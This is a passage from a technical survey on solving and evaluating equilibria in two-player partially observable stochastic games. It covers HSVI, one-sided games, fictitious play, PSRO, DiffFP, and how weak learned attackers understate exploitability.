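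$$\sigma_{h+1}\bigl((\tau_1, a_1, o_1'), (\tau_2, a_2, o_2')\bigr) = \sigma_h(\tau_1, \tau_2)\, \pi_1(a_1 \mid \tau_1)\, \pi_2(a_2 \mid \tau_2)\, \Pr(o_1', o_2' \mid \tau_1, \tau_2, a_1, a_2).$$

Nothing in this update is random, because the planner averages over everything that could happen. The game therefore becomes a fully observed game whose states are probability distributions. It resembles the common-information method with no common information at all, so that prescriptions have to cover a player's entire history. The value satisfies

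$$V_h(\sigma_h) = \max_{\pi_{1,h}} \min_{\pi_{2,h}} \bigl[ r_h(\sigma_h, \pi_h) + V_{h+1}(\sigma_{h+1}) \bigr],$$

where $\pi_{i,h}$ is the part of player $i$'s policy that applies to step $h$, and $r_h$ is the expected reward at that step.

In the pursuit game, the evader's probability $p$ of moving to L determines the occupancy state at step 2. The value of that step is the pursuer's best-response value from before,

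$$W(p) = \max\{\,1 - p,\;\; 0.8 + 0.8p,\;\; 2p\,\},$$

with one line each for always searching R, following the signal and always searching L. At step 1 the evader minimises $W(p)$. Backward induction works here because the planner solves step 2 for every possible $p$ before choosing one.

Finding the value this way does not yet give the pursuer a safe policy. At the minimum, $p = 1/9$, following the signal is a best response, but the evader can exploit a pursuer who always does so. *HSVI for zs-POSGs Using Concavity, Convexity and Lipschitz Properties* (Delage, Buffet and Dibangoye, 2022) sets up the planner's game by assuming that each player publicly announces how they will act at each step, which real opponents have no reason to do. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* drops this assumption and proves that the value equation still holds. Its algorithm stores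 complete policies for the remaining steps and mixes them into a policy that is safe from the start of the game.

### Narrowing the bounds

The algorithm is a form of heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which Trey Smith and Reid Simmons developed for POMDPs. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of every occupancy state, and repeats three steps:

1. Start from the beginning of the game and let each player act optimistically, player 1 as if the upper bound were correct and player 2 as if the lower bound were.
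2. Follow the resulting occupancy states forward until the bounds are close enough or the game ends.
3. Go back along the same path and tighten both bounds.

The algorithm stops when the upper and lower bounds on the game's value at the start differ by at most ε. The stored policies that guarantee these bounds form an ε-Nash equilibrium.

In the pursuit game, every pursuer policy gives a line that lies on or below $W$, so the highest known line at each $p$ is a lower bound. Because $W$ is convex, a line segment joining two known points on it is an upper bound between them. Suppose the algorithm starts with the lines $1-p$ and $2p$ and the points $W(0) = 1$ and $W(1) = 2$.

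| Known so far | Lower bound on the game's value | Upper bound | Next $p$ to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines, two points | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Add the line $0.8 + 0.8p$ and the value at 1/3 | 8/9 | 1 | 1/9 |
| Add the value at 1/9 | 8/9 | 8/9 | finished |

The line for always searching R crosses the line for following the signal at $p = 1/9$. The pursuer's equilibrium policy mixes the two with probabilities 4/9 and 5/9, respectively, which gives a flat line at 8/9.

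In larger games, convexity and the corresponding concavity for the other player only relate some occupancy states to one another. To cover the rest, the algorithm uses Lipschitz continuity. If rewards range from $r_{\min}$ to $r_{\max}$, then

$$|V_h(\sigma) - V_h(\sigma')| \le \tfrac12\,(H - h + 1)\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})\, \|\sigma - \sigma'\|_1.$$

This holds because the return of any fixed pair of policies is linear in the occupancy state. A bound on the value at one occupancy state therefore also bounds the value at nearby ones. Finitely many small balls cover the space of occupancy states, so the search must end after finitely many rounds.

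The number of balls can still be very large. In a four-step game with rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs balls with a radius below $\varepsilon/9$. If each player has two actions and two observations, the balls must cover distributions over as many as 16,384 pairs of histories.

### How large a game can these methods solve?

The HSVI paper tested its algorithm on games with two to four states. The table gives the time each method took to reach an error of 1% of the possible range of returns, or its remaining error if it had not finished after an hour. The linear program computes an exact solution.

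| Game | $H$ | Linear program | CFR+ | HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive Tiger | 2 | 1 s | 18 s | 6 s |
| Competitive Tiger | 3 | 48 s | 30 min | 3.8% |
| Competitive Tiger | 4 | 14 min | no result | 4.8% |
| Recycling Robot | 3 | 1 s | 13 min | 4 min |
| Recycling Robot | 4 | 13 s | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Recycling Robot | 5 | no result | no result | 10.7% |

The linear program was the fastest method when it could finish. In Competitive Tiger, each player has four actions and three observations, so the last step alone adds up to 48 million entries to the payoff table at $H = 4$ and 6.9 billion at $H = 5$. HSVI still returned a result at longer horizons, partly because it merges histories that leave a player with the same beliefs about everything else.

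More recent methods reach longer horizons. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) led to a solver that improves values at a growing sample of occupancy states. Each improvement requires solving one large linear program. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) splits that program into smaller ones by having the planner choose player 1's rule for the step first and player 2's second, although the players still move simultaneously in the game. Each improvement then takes time polynomial in the amount of stored information, but that amount can grow exponentially with the horizon. On a ten-step game called Adversarial Tiger, the new method took 287 seconds to reach an exploitability of 0.02, while the older one took 7,648 seconds to reach 0.05. At 14 steps, the new method reached an exploitability of 0.18 in about half an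 hour.

*Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, October 2026) presents an algorithm that keeps one policy per player instead of trying to cover the space of occupancy states. It calculates an improvement to each policy along the path that the current policies produce, then averages that improvement into the old policy. In 32 minutes, it solved a 100-step version of the radio-channel game in which one node tries to minimise the reward. The estimated exploitability was 0.03 and the value 1.06. On a 100-step Recycling Robot game, the exploitability was 0.68 and the value about 4.9, so the policies were much further from equilibrium. The paper proves that the policies converge to an equilibrium under certain conditions, but it does not prove how close they are after a given time.

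Reaching a horizon of 100 does not require searching a tree with $4^{100}$ histories, because these games contain a great deal of repetition. In the earlier 2026 comparison, a plain version of CFR+ ran out of memory on Recycling Robot at five steps. In the October comparison, Escudie and colleagues gave CFR+ a representation that merges equivalent histories, and it also reached 100 steps, with an exploitability of 2. A game of the same length with less repetition could be far harder.

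### When one player sees everything

These games are much easier to solve if player 2 sees the state and everything player 1 sees and does. Karel Horák, Branislav Bošanský and their co-authors call this a one-sided game. Player 1's history is common information in such a game, so both players can base their policies on a common belief $b$ about the state. This belief has one number per state however long the game lasts, whereas an occupancy state has one for every pair of histories.

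In security problems, a defender may want a policy that works even against a perfectly informed attacker. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) gave the first algorithm for discounted, infinite-horizon pursuit games in which the evader always knows where the pursuers are. The value of such a game depends only on the pursuers' positions and their belief about where the evader is.

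If player 1 fixes a policy, an informed opponent can choose the best response separately for each starting state. The worst-case return is therefore an average over the states weighted by the belief $b$, so it is linear in $b$. The value $V(b)$ is the maximum of such linear functions, so it is convex, like $W(p)$ in the pursuit game. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) describes the resulting version of HSVI. The lower bound consists of linear functions, the upper bound is the lower convex hull of known points, and the algorithm tightens both by solving one-step games.

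The common belief still depends on player 2's policy, because player 2's actions may affect what player 1 observes. Player 1 cannot check that player 2 follows the assumed policy, so player 1 needs a policy whose guarantee holds even if the belief is wrong.

### Corrupted observations

*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, September 2026) uses the one-sided solver to study attacks on an agent's sensors. In its model, an adversary sees the true state $s$ and reports some state from an allowed set $B(s)$ to the agent. The agent acts on the report, and the true state then changes. Earlier work mostly assumed that both sides ignore the past, but an agent with memory may notice that a sequence of reports is implausible.

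In this model the adversary moves first, but the solver requires simultaneous moves. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore split every step into two half-steps. The adversary chooses a report in the first, and the agent chooses an action in the second. In each half-step, the other player has only a dummy action. To keep the total return unchanged, they replace the discount factor $\gamma$ with $\sqrt{\gamma}$ and divide the rewards by $\sqrt{\gamma}$. An ε-Nash equilibrium of the new game is then an ε-Nash equilibrium of the old one. They also prove that some of these games have no policy that is optimal for every initial distribution over states, so the result depends on the initial distribution.

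Memory can help either side. In a two-step example, the agent's value is 0.25 if neither player has memory and 0 if both do. In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, memory helped the agent:

| Players | Agent's value in Freeway |
|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.857 |
| Both with memory | between 0.81658 and 0.81687 |
| Both without memory | about 0.759 |

Freeway took only two seconds for 12 steps, because many courses of play lead to equivalent situations. From the usual starting position, the agent could play optimally without looking at the screen, so the test added uncertainty by using two similar-looking starting positions with equal probability.

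Random games were harder. With four actions, eight-step games took an average of 52 seconds to solve, and a ten-step game with 3.1 million states took about 37 minutes. Every two extra steps multiplied the time by 20 to 30.

### Continuous states seen through a neural network

One-sided games can also have continuous states. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) considers a game in which one player observes the world only through a neural network, such as an image classifier with a finite number of outputs, and the other knows the exact state. A network of piecewise linear units divides the state space into polyhedra, and all states in the same polyhedron produce the same output. HSVI can then store its bounds as functions on polyhedra instead of on a grid, but operations on polyhedra require a lot of computation.

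*HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024) uses the bounds to choose actions during play. The partially informed player repeatedly solves the rest of the game, using the lower bound to keep each new plan consistent with earlier guarantees. The fully informed player tracks what the opponent probably believes and uses the upper bound to stay within ε of the game's value at the initial belief.

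### Replacing the state space with samples

If both players have private information and the state is continuous, an algorithm can represent the distribution of the state by random samples. Becker and Sunberg (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods*, build a tree whose nodes are joint histories. Because a joint history includes all past actions, the distribution of the state at each node does not depend on the policies, and the node can store it as $C$ weighted particles. The algorithm moves the particles according to the transition kernel and reweights them by how likely each makes the next joint observation. It groups the nodes that a player cannot tell apart and requires the player to use the same policy at all of them, so that the policy uses only information the player has. It then runs regret minimisation on this tree.

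Let $\delta_i$ be the most that player $i$ could gain by deviating in the sampled game, and let $E_i$ be the largest error in player $i$'s estimated return for any joint policy. Then

$$\text{Expl}(\pi) \le \sum_i (\delta_i + 2E_i),$$

because sampling may undervalue a deviation by $E_i$ and overvalue the current policy by the same amount. If rewards are known exactly, the probability that the sampling errors exceed their stated limits is at most

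$$5\,n\,|\Pi|\,(4C)^{H+1} e^{-Ck^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of players, $|\Pi|$ is the number of deterministic joint policies, and $k$ depends on the error allowed. The number of states does not appear, so the bound is no worse for a continuous state space than for a small finite one.

The bound still requires finitely many actions and observations, and the tree still grows exponentially with the horizon. Becker and Sunberg take $|\Pi|$ to be the number of joint histories, but a policy chooses an action at each of those histories, so the number of policies is doubly exponential in $H$. To offset this in the bound, the number of particles would have to grow about as fast as the number of histories.

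They tested the method on a two-dimensional game of tag. The pursuer and the evader each move in one of four directions, and each sees only which quadrant the other is in. The pursuer receives a payoff of 1 for coming within 0.1 of the evader. With five steps, 100 particles per node and 1,000 rounds of regret minimisation, solving the game 100 times took about 20 minutes on a laptop. The resulting policies were highly random, which no single-player planner would produce.

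The theoretical bound is too high to be useful in this test. With 100 particles, it allows an exploitability of more than 1.6 times the largest possible return, which is more than any pair of policies in this game can reach. Becker and Sunberg call their bounds extremely loose, and estimated exploitability with an approximate best response instead.

### When only the payoffs are hidden

Continuous actions are much easier to handle when the only hidden information is which of $I$ payoff functions applies. Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games*, study games in which player 1 knows the payoff function, player 2 has only a belief about it, and both see all positions and actions. They prove that at each decision point player 1 needs to mix at most $I$ actions and player 2 at most $I + 1$, even if infinitely many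 are available. They call these actions prototypes.

Player 1's actions both change the physical state and reveal information. Suppose player 1 knows which of two payoff functions applies, while player 2 thinks each is equally likely. If player 1 reveals nothing, player 1's expected loss is 3, but it would be only 1 if player 2's belief in the first function were 1/4 or 3/4. Player 1 can produce these beliefs by taking action A with probability 1/4 and action B with probability 3/4 under the first payoff function, and the reverse under the second. By Bayes' rule, A lowers player 2's belief in the first function to 1/4 and B raises it to 3/4, so player 1's expected loss falls to 1.

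In general, player 1 can achieve any weighted average of the losses at different beliefs, as long as the same weights average those beliefs to the current one. With $I$ payoff functions, the best average needs at most $I$ beliefs, by an argument like the one that limited the number of actions in separable games. A related argument gives a bound of $I + 1$ for player 2.

If each player has $U$ actions and the game lasts $K$ steps, the full tree has $U^{2K}$ branches. With prototypes, player 1's problem has $I^K$ branches and player 2's has $(I+1)^K$. Both numbers still grow exponentially with $K$, but they do not depend on $U$.

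Ghimire and colleagues applied this to a simplified game of American football with 22 players, ten time steps and two possible plays for the offence, a run or a throw. A grid with ten values for each coordinate of each player's acceleration would give a tree with $10^{440}$ branches. With prototypes, the offence's problem has 1,024 branches and the defence's has 59,049. Solving the game took 30 minutes on a laptop, and the offence learned to hide which play it had chosen for the first half second.

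The theorem limits the number of prototypes, but the algorithm must find them by gradient steps on a function that is neither convex nor concave. The exploitability of the football policies is therefore only estimated. The algorithm can be checked directly on a simpler game with a known solution, in which player 1 should hide the true target for 0.5 seconds. The computed policy hid it for 0.60 seconds on average.

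The theorem also assumes that the players' movements are deterministic and that, at each instant, neither player would benefit from seeing the other's move first. If movement is random, player 1 cannot control player 2's belief precisely, and the same calculation gives only a lower bound on player 1's loss.

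## How are equilibria approximated in large continuous games, and how is the error measured?

The methods of the previous section produce policies with an error bound, but they become impractical when both players have private information, the actions are continuous and the game lasts many steps. Researchers then usually represent policies as neural networks and improve them through simulated play. Some of these methods would reach an equilibrium if every best response were exact, but trained responses are not, so researchers have to estimate ε afterwards. The estimate also requires a best response, and a poor one makes the error look smaller than it is.

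### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player repeatedly computes a best response to the average of the opponent's earlier policies and adds that response to their own average. To play an average of 100 policies, a player draws one of them before the game starts and uses it until the end.

In the pursuit game, suppose the evader starts at L and the pursuer starts by following the signal, which it also does whenever there is a tie. After 10 rounds, the evader's average policy moves to L with probability 0.10, and the pair of average policies has an exploitability of 0.18. After 100 rounds, the probability is 0.12 and the exploitability is 0.044. The average policies approach the equilibrium, but the individual best responses never converge. In round 100, the evader moves to L with certainty, which would lose 2 to a pursuer who knew it.

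With exact best responses, the averages converge in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Approximate responses are enough if their errors and the weights given to new responses both shrink to zero, and those weights sum to infinity. Fictitious play can fail to converge outside zero-sum games, as Lloyd Shapley showed with a two-player game in which each player has three actions.

Convergence can also be slow. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, ran it with exact best responses on a version of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves and lose their turn if they choose an occupied square. After 512 rounds the exploitability was 0.287, while CFR+ had reached 0.0005. When a neural network has to learn each best response, every round is a complete reinforcement-learning problem, and few projects can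 run 512 of them.

### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives all the old policies fixed weights, including the bad ones. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose the weights by solving a small game:

1. Keep a short list of policies for each player.
2. Simulate every combination and record the average returns in a matrix.
3. Compute an equilibrium of the matrix game, which gives each player a mixture of the listed policies.
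4. Train a best response to the opponents' mixture and add it to the list.
5. Repeat until no new response earns more than the current mixture.

Starting from the same policies as before, this method solves the pursuit game exactly after two expansions. The first adds R for the evader and "always search L" for the pursuer. In the solution of the resulting matrix game, the evader chooses R and the pursuer follows the signal. The second expansion adds "always search R" for the pursuer, and the solution of the new matrix game is the equilibrium of the full game, with a value of 8/9.

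The list can become very long in other games. The search game on a six-dimensional cube needs 15,625 search points for an exact equilibrium, and PSRO adds one policy per player in each round. Mixing complete policies can also require exponentially many rounds in games with many steps, because a player who randomises separately at many histories needs a different policy for each combination of choices. A variant called extensive-form double oracle avoids this by mixing at each history.

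Training a separate response for every player is expensive. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, instead record one set of games and train all the responses on it. The recorded games may miss situations that a good response would reach, so players depart from their mixtures with probability $\delta$ while the data are collected. In a finite two-player zero-sum game whose payoffs span a range $R$, suppose each response is within $\varepsilon'$ of the best response to these perturbed opponents. When the procedure stops, the mixtures are then an ε-Nash equilibrium with

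$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon' + 2R\delta.$$

In Leduc poker, the most accurate version with shared data alone used $\delta = 0.5$ and came close to standard PSRO with half as many training games. But at $\delta = 0.5$ the second term equals $R$, the most any player can gain, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for this version. The evidence for its accuracy is the measured exploitability, which is exact in a game as small as Leduc poker.

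### Descending on exploitability

Another approach treats exploitability as a function to minimise. In the game where player 2 pays player 1 the amount $xy$ and both actions lie in $[-1,1]$, player 1 could earn $|y|$ and player 2 could earn $|x|$ by deviating, so

$$\text{Expl}(x,y) = (|y| - xy) + (|x| + xy) = |x| + |y|.$$

Ordinary gradient play spirals away from the equilibrium in this game, but gradient descent on $|x| + |y|$ moves both actions steadily towards zero. However, each step of this descent requires the players' best responses.

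*ApproxED*, by Martin and Sandholm, learns the responses and the strategies together. In one version, a neural network takes the current strategies as input and outputs a response for each player. Training adjusts the strategies to reduce the estimated exploitability and the network to increase it. Because its output depends on the strategies, the network does not have to relearn an old response when a player returns to an old strategy. The other version keeps ten candidate responses per player and uses the one with the highest current payoff. The weaker candidates also keep training, with less weight, because otherwise one could dominate and the rest would never improve.

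Martin and Sandholm ran 64 trials per game. Both versions converged in Shapley's three-action game and in three-player matching pennies, where all the gradient methods they compared diverged. But if the learned responses are poor, the method minimises an underestimate of exploitability, and the strategies may move to wherever the responses are weakest.

Computing exact best responses removes this problem, but others remain. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) used linear programs to compute them in three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, a game that no known exact algorithm has solved. After 20,000 steps, descending on the sum of the players' gains left an NE-gap of 0.0016, compared with 0.0236 when descending on the NE-gap itself. The sum works better because it is smoother. The NE-gap is the largest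 gain, so it depends on only one player at a time, and that player can change from step to step. Fictitious play and CFR improved faster at first, but later CFR got worse and fictitious play oscillated. Ganzfried therefore also proposed starting with fictitious play and switching to descent. None of these methods is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium with three players, since exploitability is not convex and descent can stop at a local minimum.

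### A fixed number of adjustable actions

PSRO never changes a policy once it is on the list, so the list has to grow. The 2024 method by Martin and Sandholm keeps the number of actions fixed and moves the actions themselves. Each player has, for example, ten points in a continuous action space and a probability for each. Two adjustments happen at the same time:

- The probabilities change to reduce exploitability in the small game that contains only the listed actions.
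- Each listed action moves in the direction that raises its payoff against the opponents' current mixtures. The best action moves fastest and the worst moves slowest. With three actions, the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

The method uses constant memory and does not require an exact equilibrium of the small game or a global best response. With one action per player, it reduces to ordinary gradient play. In the game with payoff $(x-y)^2$, where player 1 must mix −1 and 1, the method converged once player 1 had two actions.

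The method converges in general only if the list is long enough to approximate an equilibrium and the actions do not all get stuck at local peaks. Martin and Sandholm leave a convergence proof to future work, along with games that have several steps and private observations. In those games, each list entry would have to be a policy with memory, such as a recurrent neural network, instead of a point.

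### Planning during play with sampled beliefs

The methods so far do all their computing before the game starts. Krusniak and colleagues compute policies during play, for robots that have to respond to a new situation without weeks of training. The planner stores 1,000 particles, each with a possible state and a possible record of every player's recent observations. At each time step, the planner does the following:

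1. It draws ten particles and simulates the next six steps from each, using a neural network for each player that maps that player's recent observations to an action.
2. It calculates how each player's cost would change with the network's weights, and moves each player's weights to lower that player's cost. It repeats this about 100 times.
3. The robot takes the first planned action.
4. All particles move forward one step, with new simulated observations.

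The players' plans depend on what they will see later, so a robot may move to see more. In one test, an evading drone starts between two places where the pursuer might be. Under a good plan, the drone turns to look at one of them and then flees in a direction that depends on what it sees.

The planner should update most of each player's particles without that player's real observations, because the opponents plan without knowing them. But errors build up if it never uses those observations, so it applies them to 10% of the particles.

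This gradient play would need a known, differentiable game, an equilibrium without randomisation (which some pursuit games lack) and a starting point from which the gradients lead to that equilibrium. Even then, the players may find different equilibria. In one example, the pursuer expects the evader to turn right at the boundary, but the evader turns left. Computing several equilibria and spreading the particles among them reduced this problem.

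In 20 trials of a pursuit game, planning for future observations reduced the pursuer's average cost, which is based on its distance to the evader, from 12.58 to 9.97 when the evader did not plan for them. When drones could hide behind obstacles, such planning helped the pursuer but hurt the evader, perhaps because six steps of memory were too few. In the basic game, 100 gradient steps took about 8.5 seconds per player, which is too slow for a flying robot. The comparisons show that planning for observations usually beats ignoring them, but they do not estimate ε, because nobody trained an opponent to exploit the resulting policies.

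### A worked case: DiffFP

*DiffFP*, by Karthikeyan and Pant, applies fictitious play to continuous two-player zero-sum POMGs. Its best responses are diffusion policies, which can mix distant actions.

A diffusion policy produces an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. To train it, the algorithm takes a good action $a_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\xi$:

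$$a_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, a_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \xi.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero as $t$ grows, so later versions are almost pure noise. A neural network learns to predict $\xi$ from $a_t$, $t$ and the player's observation. If half the good actions are near −1 and half are near 1, removing the predicted noise gives an action near −1 or 1, and rarely one in between.

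Each round of fictitious play trains such a policy against opponents drawn from the pool of earlier best responses:

1. Play against the drawn opponents and store the actions and rewards.
2. Train a second network, the critic, to estimate the long-run return of any action.
3. Move the stored actions slightly in the direction that the critic rates higher.
4. Train the diffusion policy to reproduce the improved actions.

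The finished policy then joins the pool. The convergence theorem for approximate fictitious play would apply if the errors of these responses shrank to zero, but the training does not ensure that. The critic may be wrong, and improving an action in small steps can lead to a local maximum.

Karthikeyan and Pant tested the method in a car-racing game and in two games with moving particles. In one particle game, a team tries to reach a hidden target while misleading an adversary. In the other, several adversaries chase one evader. The baselines used the same fictitious-play loop but learned best responses with TD3, which learns deterministic policies; SAC, which learns stochastic ones; or QSM, another diffusion method.

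In the racing game, DiffFP's exploitability curve fell faster and more smoothly than the others. During training, the cars went from needing 80 steps to complete a section of track to needing 45. The abstract reports up to 3 times faster convergence and success rates 30 times higher on average. The differences in the racing trials against QSM are smaller:

| Racing test, 20 trials each | DiffFP | QSM |
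|---|---|---|
| Attacker closed the gap or overtook | 12 | 3 |
| Attacker crashed | 1 | 4 |
| Crashed when racing unfamiliar opponents | 4 | 11 |

If we treat the trials as independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates in the first row are about 39–78% and 5–36%. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, at least for these trained policies. Retraining from scratch might produce different policies.

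The particle results were more mixed. In the chasing game, DiffFP's adversaries caught SAC's evader in 25 of 100 games, while QSM's adversaries caught it in 58. A DiffFP evader escaped QSM's adversaries 64 times, and a QSM evader escaped DiffFP's adversaries 68 times.

The exploitability curves may be unreliable. TD3 and SAC also appeared to converge to low exploitability in the racing game, yet TD3's cars drove in circles and SAC's cars often left the track. A competent driver would easily beat them, so their true exploitability must have been high. The responses used to measure it were probably no better at driving. The racing game also doesn't match the theory, since it has a collision penalty and Karthikeyan and Pant describe it as general-sum.

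DiffFP's policies also see only the current observation, and the delayed pursuit game showed that this restriction can hide a profitable deviation. Fictitious play can itself create such deviations, because a player who draws one policy and keeps it for a whole game reveals that policy through early actions. Suppose a hider and a searcher each choose left or right in two rounds, and both rounds look the same to a player without memory. A deterministic hider without memory must then hide in the same place twice. Fictitious play among such players leads to a hider who plays "left twice" or "right twice" with equal probability, and a searcher without memory finds this hider once on average. A searcher who remembers the first round knows where the hider will be in the second, and so finds the hider 1.5 times on average. Remembering gains the searcher 0.5, but the measured exploitability is zero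 because it considers only deviations without memory. An exploitability curve for DiffFP therefore measures, at best, the gain available to players without memory.

### Why a weak attacker makes a policy look safe

An attacker is a policy $\hat\pi_i$ that a researcher trains against fixed opponents in order to estimate a best response. No attacker can earn more than a true best response, so

$$V_i(\hat\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \;\le\; V_i^{\dagger}(\pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi).$$

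The left side is the measured gain and the right side is the true gain. A large measured gain proves that a policy is exploitable, but a small one may mean either that the policy is hard to exploit or that the attacker is weak.

In the pursuit game, an attacker can ignore the signal and always search the place with the higher average winnings. If the evader moves to L with probability $p$, this attacker's expected winnings are the larger of $2p$ and $1-p$.

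| Evader's $p$ | Attacker that ignores the signal wins | Best response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| 1/3 | 0.667 | 1.067 |
| 1/2 | 1.000 | 1.200 |
| 2/3 | 1.333 | 1.333 |

The attacker's payoff equals the best-response payoff against two of these evaders but is far from it against another. The evader with $p = 1/3$ appears to be the safest, but the safest is the equilibrium evader with $p = 1/9$. Anyone who used this attacker to choose between policies would pick the wrong one, and an evader trained against it would move from $p = 1/9$ to $p = 1/3$ and become more exploitable. We can detect the error if we know the value of the game, because no evader can hold a best-responding attacker's payoff below 8/9, but in large games the value is usually unknown.

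Random variation between games adds a separate error. Against the evader with $p = 1/2$, a pursuer who follows the signal wins 1.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The 95% confidence interval for that average is about ±0.46 after 10 games and ±0.15 after 100. Karthikeyan and Pant averaged over 10 episodes per round in the racing game and 100 in the particle games. Measuring the pursuer's average winnings to within 0.005 takes about 86,000 games.

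This error can also make a gain look too large. If a researcher tests many attackers on a few games each and reports the highest average, that average may be high because of luck. Playing new games with the chosen attacker removes this bias.

### How much do learned attackers miss?

In small games, researchers can compare a learned attacker with an exact best response. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained attackers that combine a neural network with a search through continuations of the game. The search uses the opponent's policy to infer the opponent's hidden cards, which the attacker never sees. In Leduc poker and a dice game, these attackers found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability.

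The results were less reassuring in a much larger poker game, with about $4 \times 10^{13}$ information sets. Timbers and colleagues tested opponents so simple that their exploitability can be worked out by hand. They compared the learned attacker with local best response, an older poker-specific attacker that searches a few moves ahead and then uses a rule of thumb.

| Opponent | True exploitability | Learned attacker found | Local best response found |
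|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The units are big blinds (the larger of poker's two compulsory bets), summed over both seats. Each attacker missed about a third of the weakness in a case where the other found almost all of it. The rule of thumb in local best response matches a player who always calls, which explains its success against that player. Taking the higher of the two attackers' results would have found at least 98% of the weakness in every row.

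Testing a policy against a strong opponent can miss weaknesses that an opponent trained to beat it would expose, because an equilibrium policy is not optimized to exploit mistakes. In Leduc poker, a policy from a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm lost 0.72 per game to a nearly optimal policy. Its worst-case opponents would have won 2.39 per game, averaged over the two seats, which is slightly more than worst-case opponents would win against random play.

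Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that measures error exactly by computing exact best responses. They used it on five board and dice games with 6 million to 27 million information sets each. The largest game measured exactly in the 24 earlier papers they list had about 25,000. The software stores a policy as a list of sequence probabilities, as the linear program of the previous section does, and generates payoffs as needed instead of storing them. A measurement takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

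They wanted to test a common belief that ordinary policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly make successful actions more likely, do not work in games with hidden information. They compared three such methods with PSRO, neural versions of fictitious play and CFR, and another regularised method, R-NaD. They first tried 50 settings of each method in each game, with three random seeds per setting, and then ran the best five again with ten new seeds so that a setting could not win because of one lucky run. They did 7,000 runs in total.

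None of the four specialised methods outperformed the policy-gradient methods, and most did clearly worse. One of the three, magnetic mirror descent, chooses its next policy at each decision by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q(a)] - \alpha\, \text{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_t).$$

Here $q(a)$ is the estimated return of action $a$, and KL measures how much two distributions differ. The second term keeps the policy close to a reference policy $\rho$, such as uniform play, and the third keeps it close to the current policy $\pi_t$.

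A pull towards a reference point can stop the cycling of gradient play. In the game with payoff $xy$, let each player also feel a pull of strength $\alpha$ towards zero:

$$x' = x + \eta(y - \alpha x), \qquad y' = y - \eta(x + \alpha y).$$

Each step now multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{(1-\eta\alpha)^2 + \eta^2}$. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, 100 steps shrink the distance to 22% of its starting value, whereas without the pull they increase it to 164%. In most games the reference point is not an equilibrium, so a strong pull also introduces error.

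This may explain why earlier comparisons made policy gradients look bad. A randomness bonus has a similar effect, and Rudolph and colleagues found that it worked best between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the default in popular software is between 0 and 0.01. They stress that they tested only five games, four of them similar, and only one representative of each rival family, and that they limited training to 10 million steps. All five games have finitely many actions, so the ranking may differ for continuous control.

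### Attacks on self-play policies

Low exploitability means that no possible opponent can gain much against a policy, but self-play tests the policy only against the opponents that training produced. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) examined this problem in simulated-robot games, including a penalty shoot-out between two humanoids and sumo wrestling between humanoids or four-legged robots. Bansal and colleagues had trained the attacked policies in pairs for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each robot had practised against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent, much as in fictitious play. Bansal and colleagues had not measured exploitability.

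The attack holds one robot's policy fixed and trains a new opponent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiments produced opponents that beat the trained robots, so long training against many past opponents had not brought these policies close to an equilibrium. Timbers and colleagues later trained attackers that exploited their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games through self-play, so the problem also occurs in games without robots or hidden information.

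Attackers have since improved. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) trains a model to imitate the fixed policy and uses that model to help train the attacker. A better attacker can only raise the best known lower bound on a policy's exploitability, so an estimate from 2019 may be lower than what a newer attacker would find.

Czempin and Gleave proposed in 2023 to defend a policy by training it against a population of varied opponents. Karthikeyan and Pant used this approach to build a stronger test for DiffFP in the game with the hidden target. Adversaries from population training with SAC did 90% better against DiffFP than those from SAC with fictitious play, which had won 10 games out of 100. DiffFP still performed about as well overall as the population-trained method, but the test with fictitious-play adversaries had clearly understated how often it could lose.

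### What a credible report of ε contains

The studies in this section differ a great deal in how much they say about their measurements.

| Study | How it finds a best response | Attacker's budget | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karthikeyan and Pant, *DiffFP* | learned, without memory | not stated | 10 or 100 evaluation games, number of seeds not stated |
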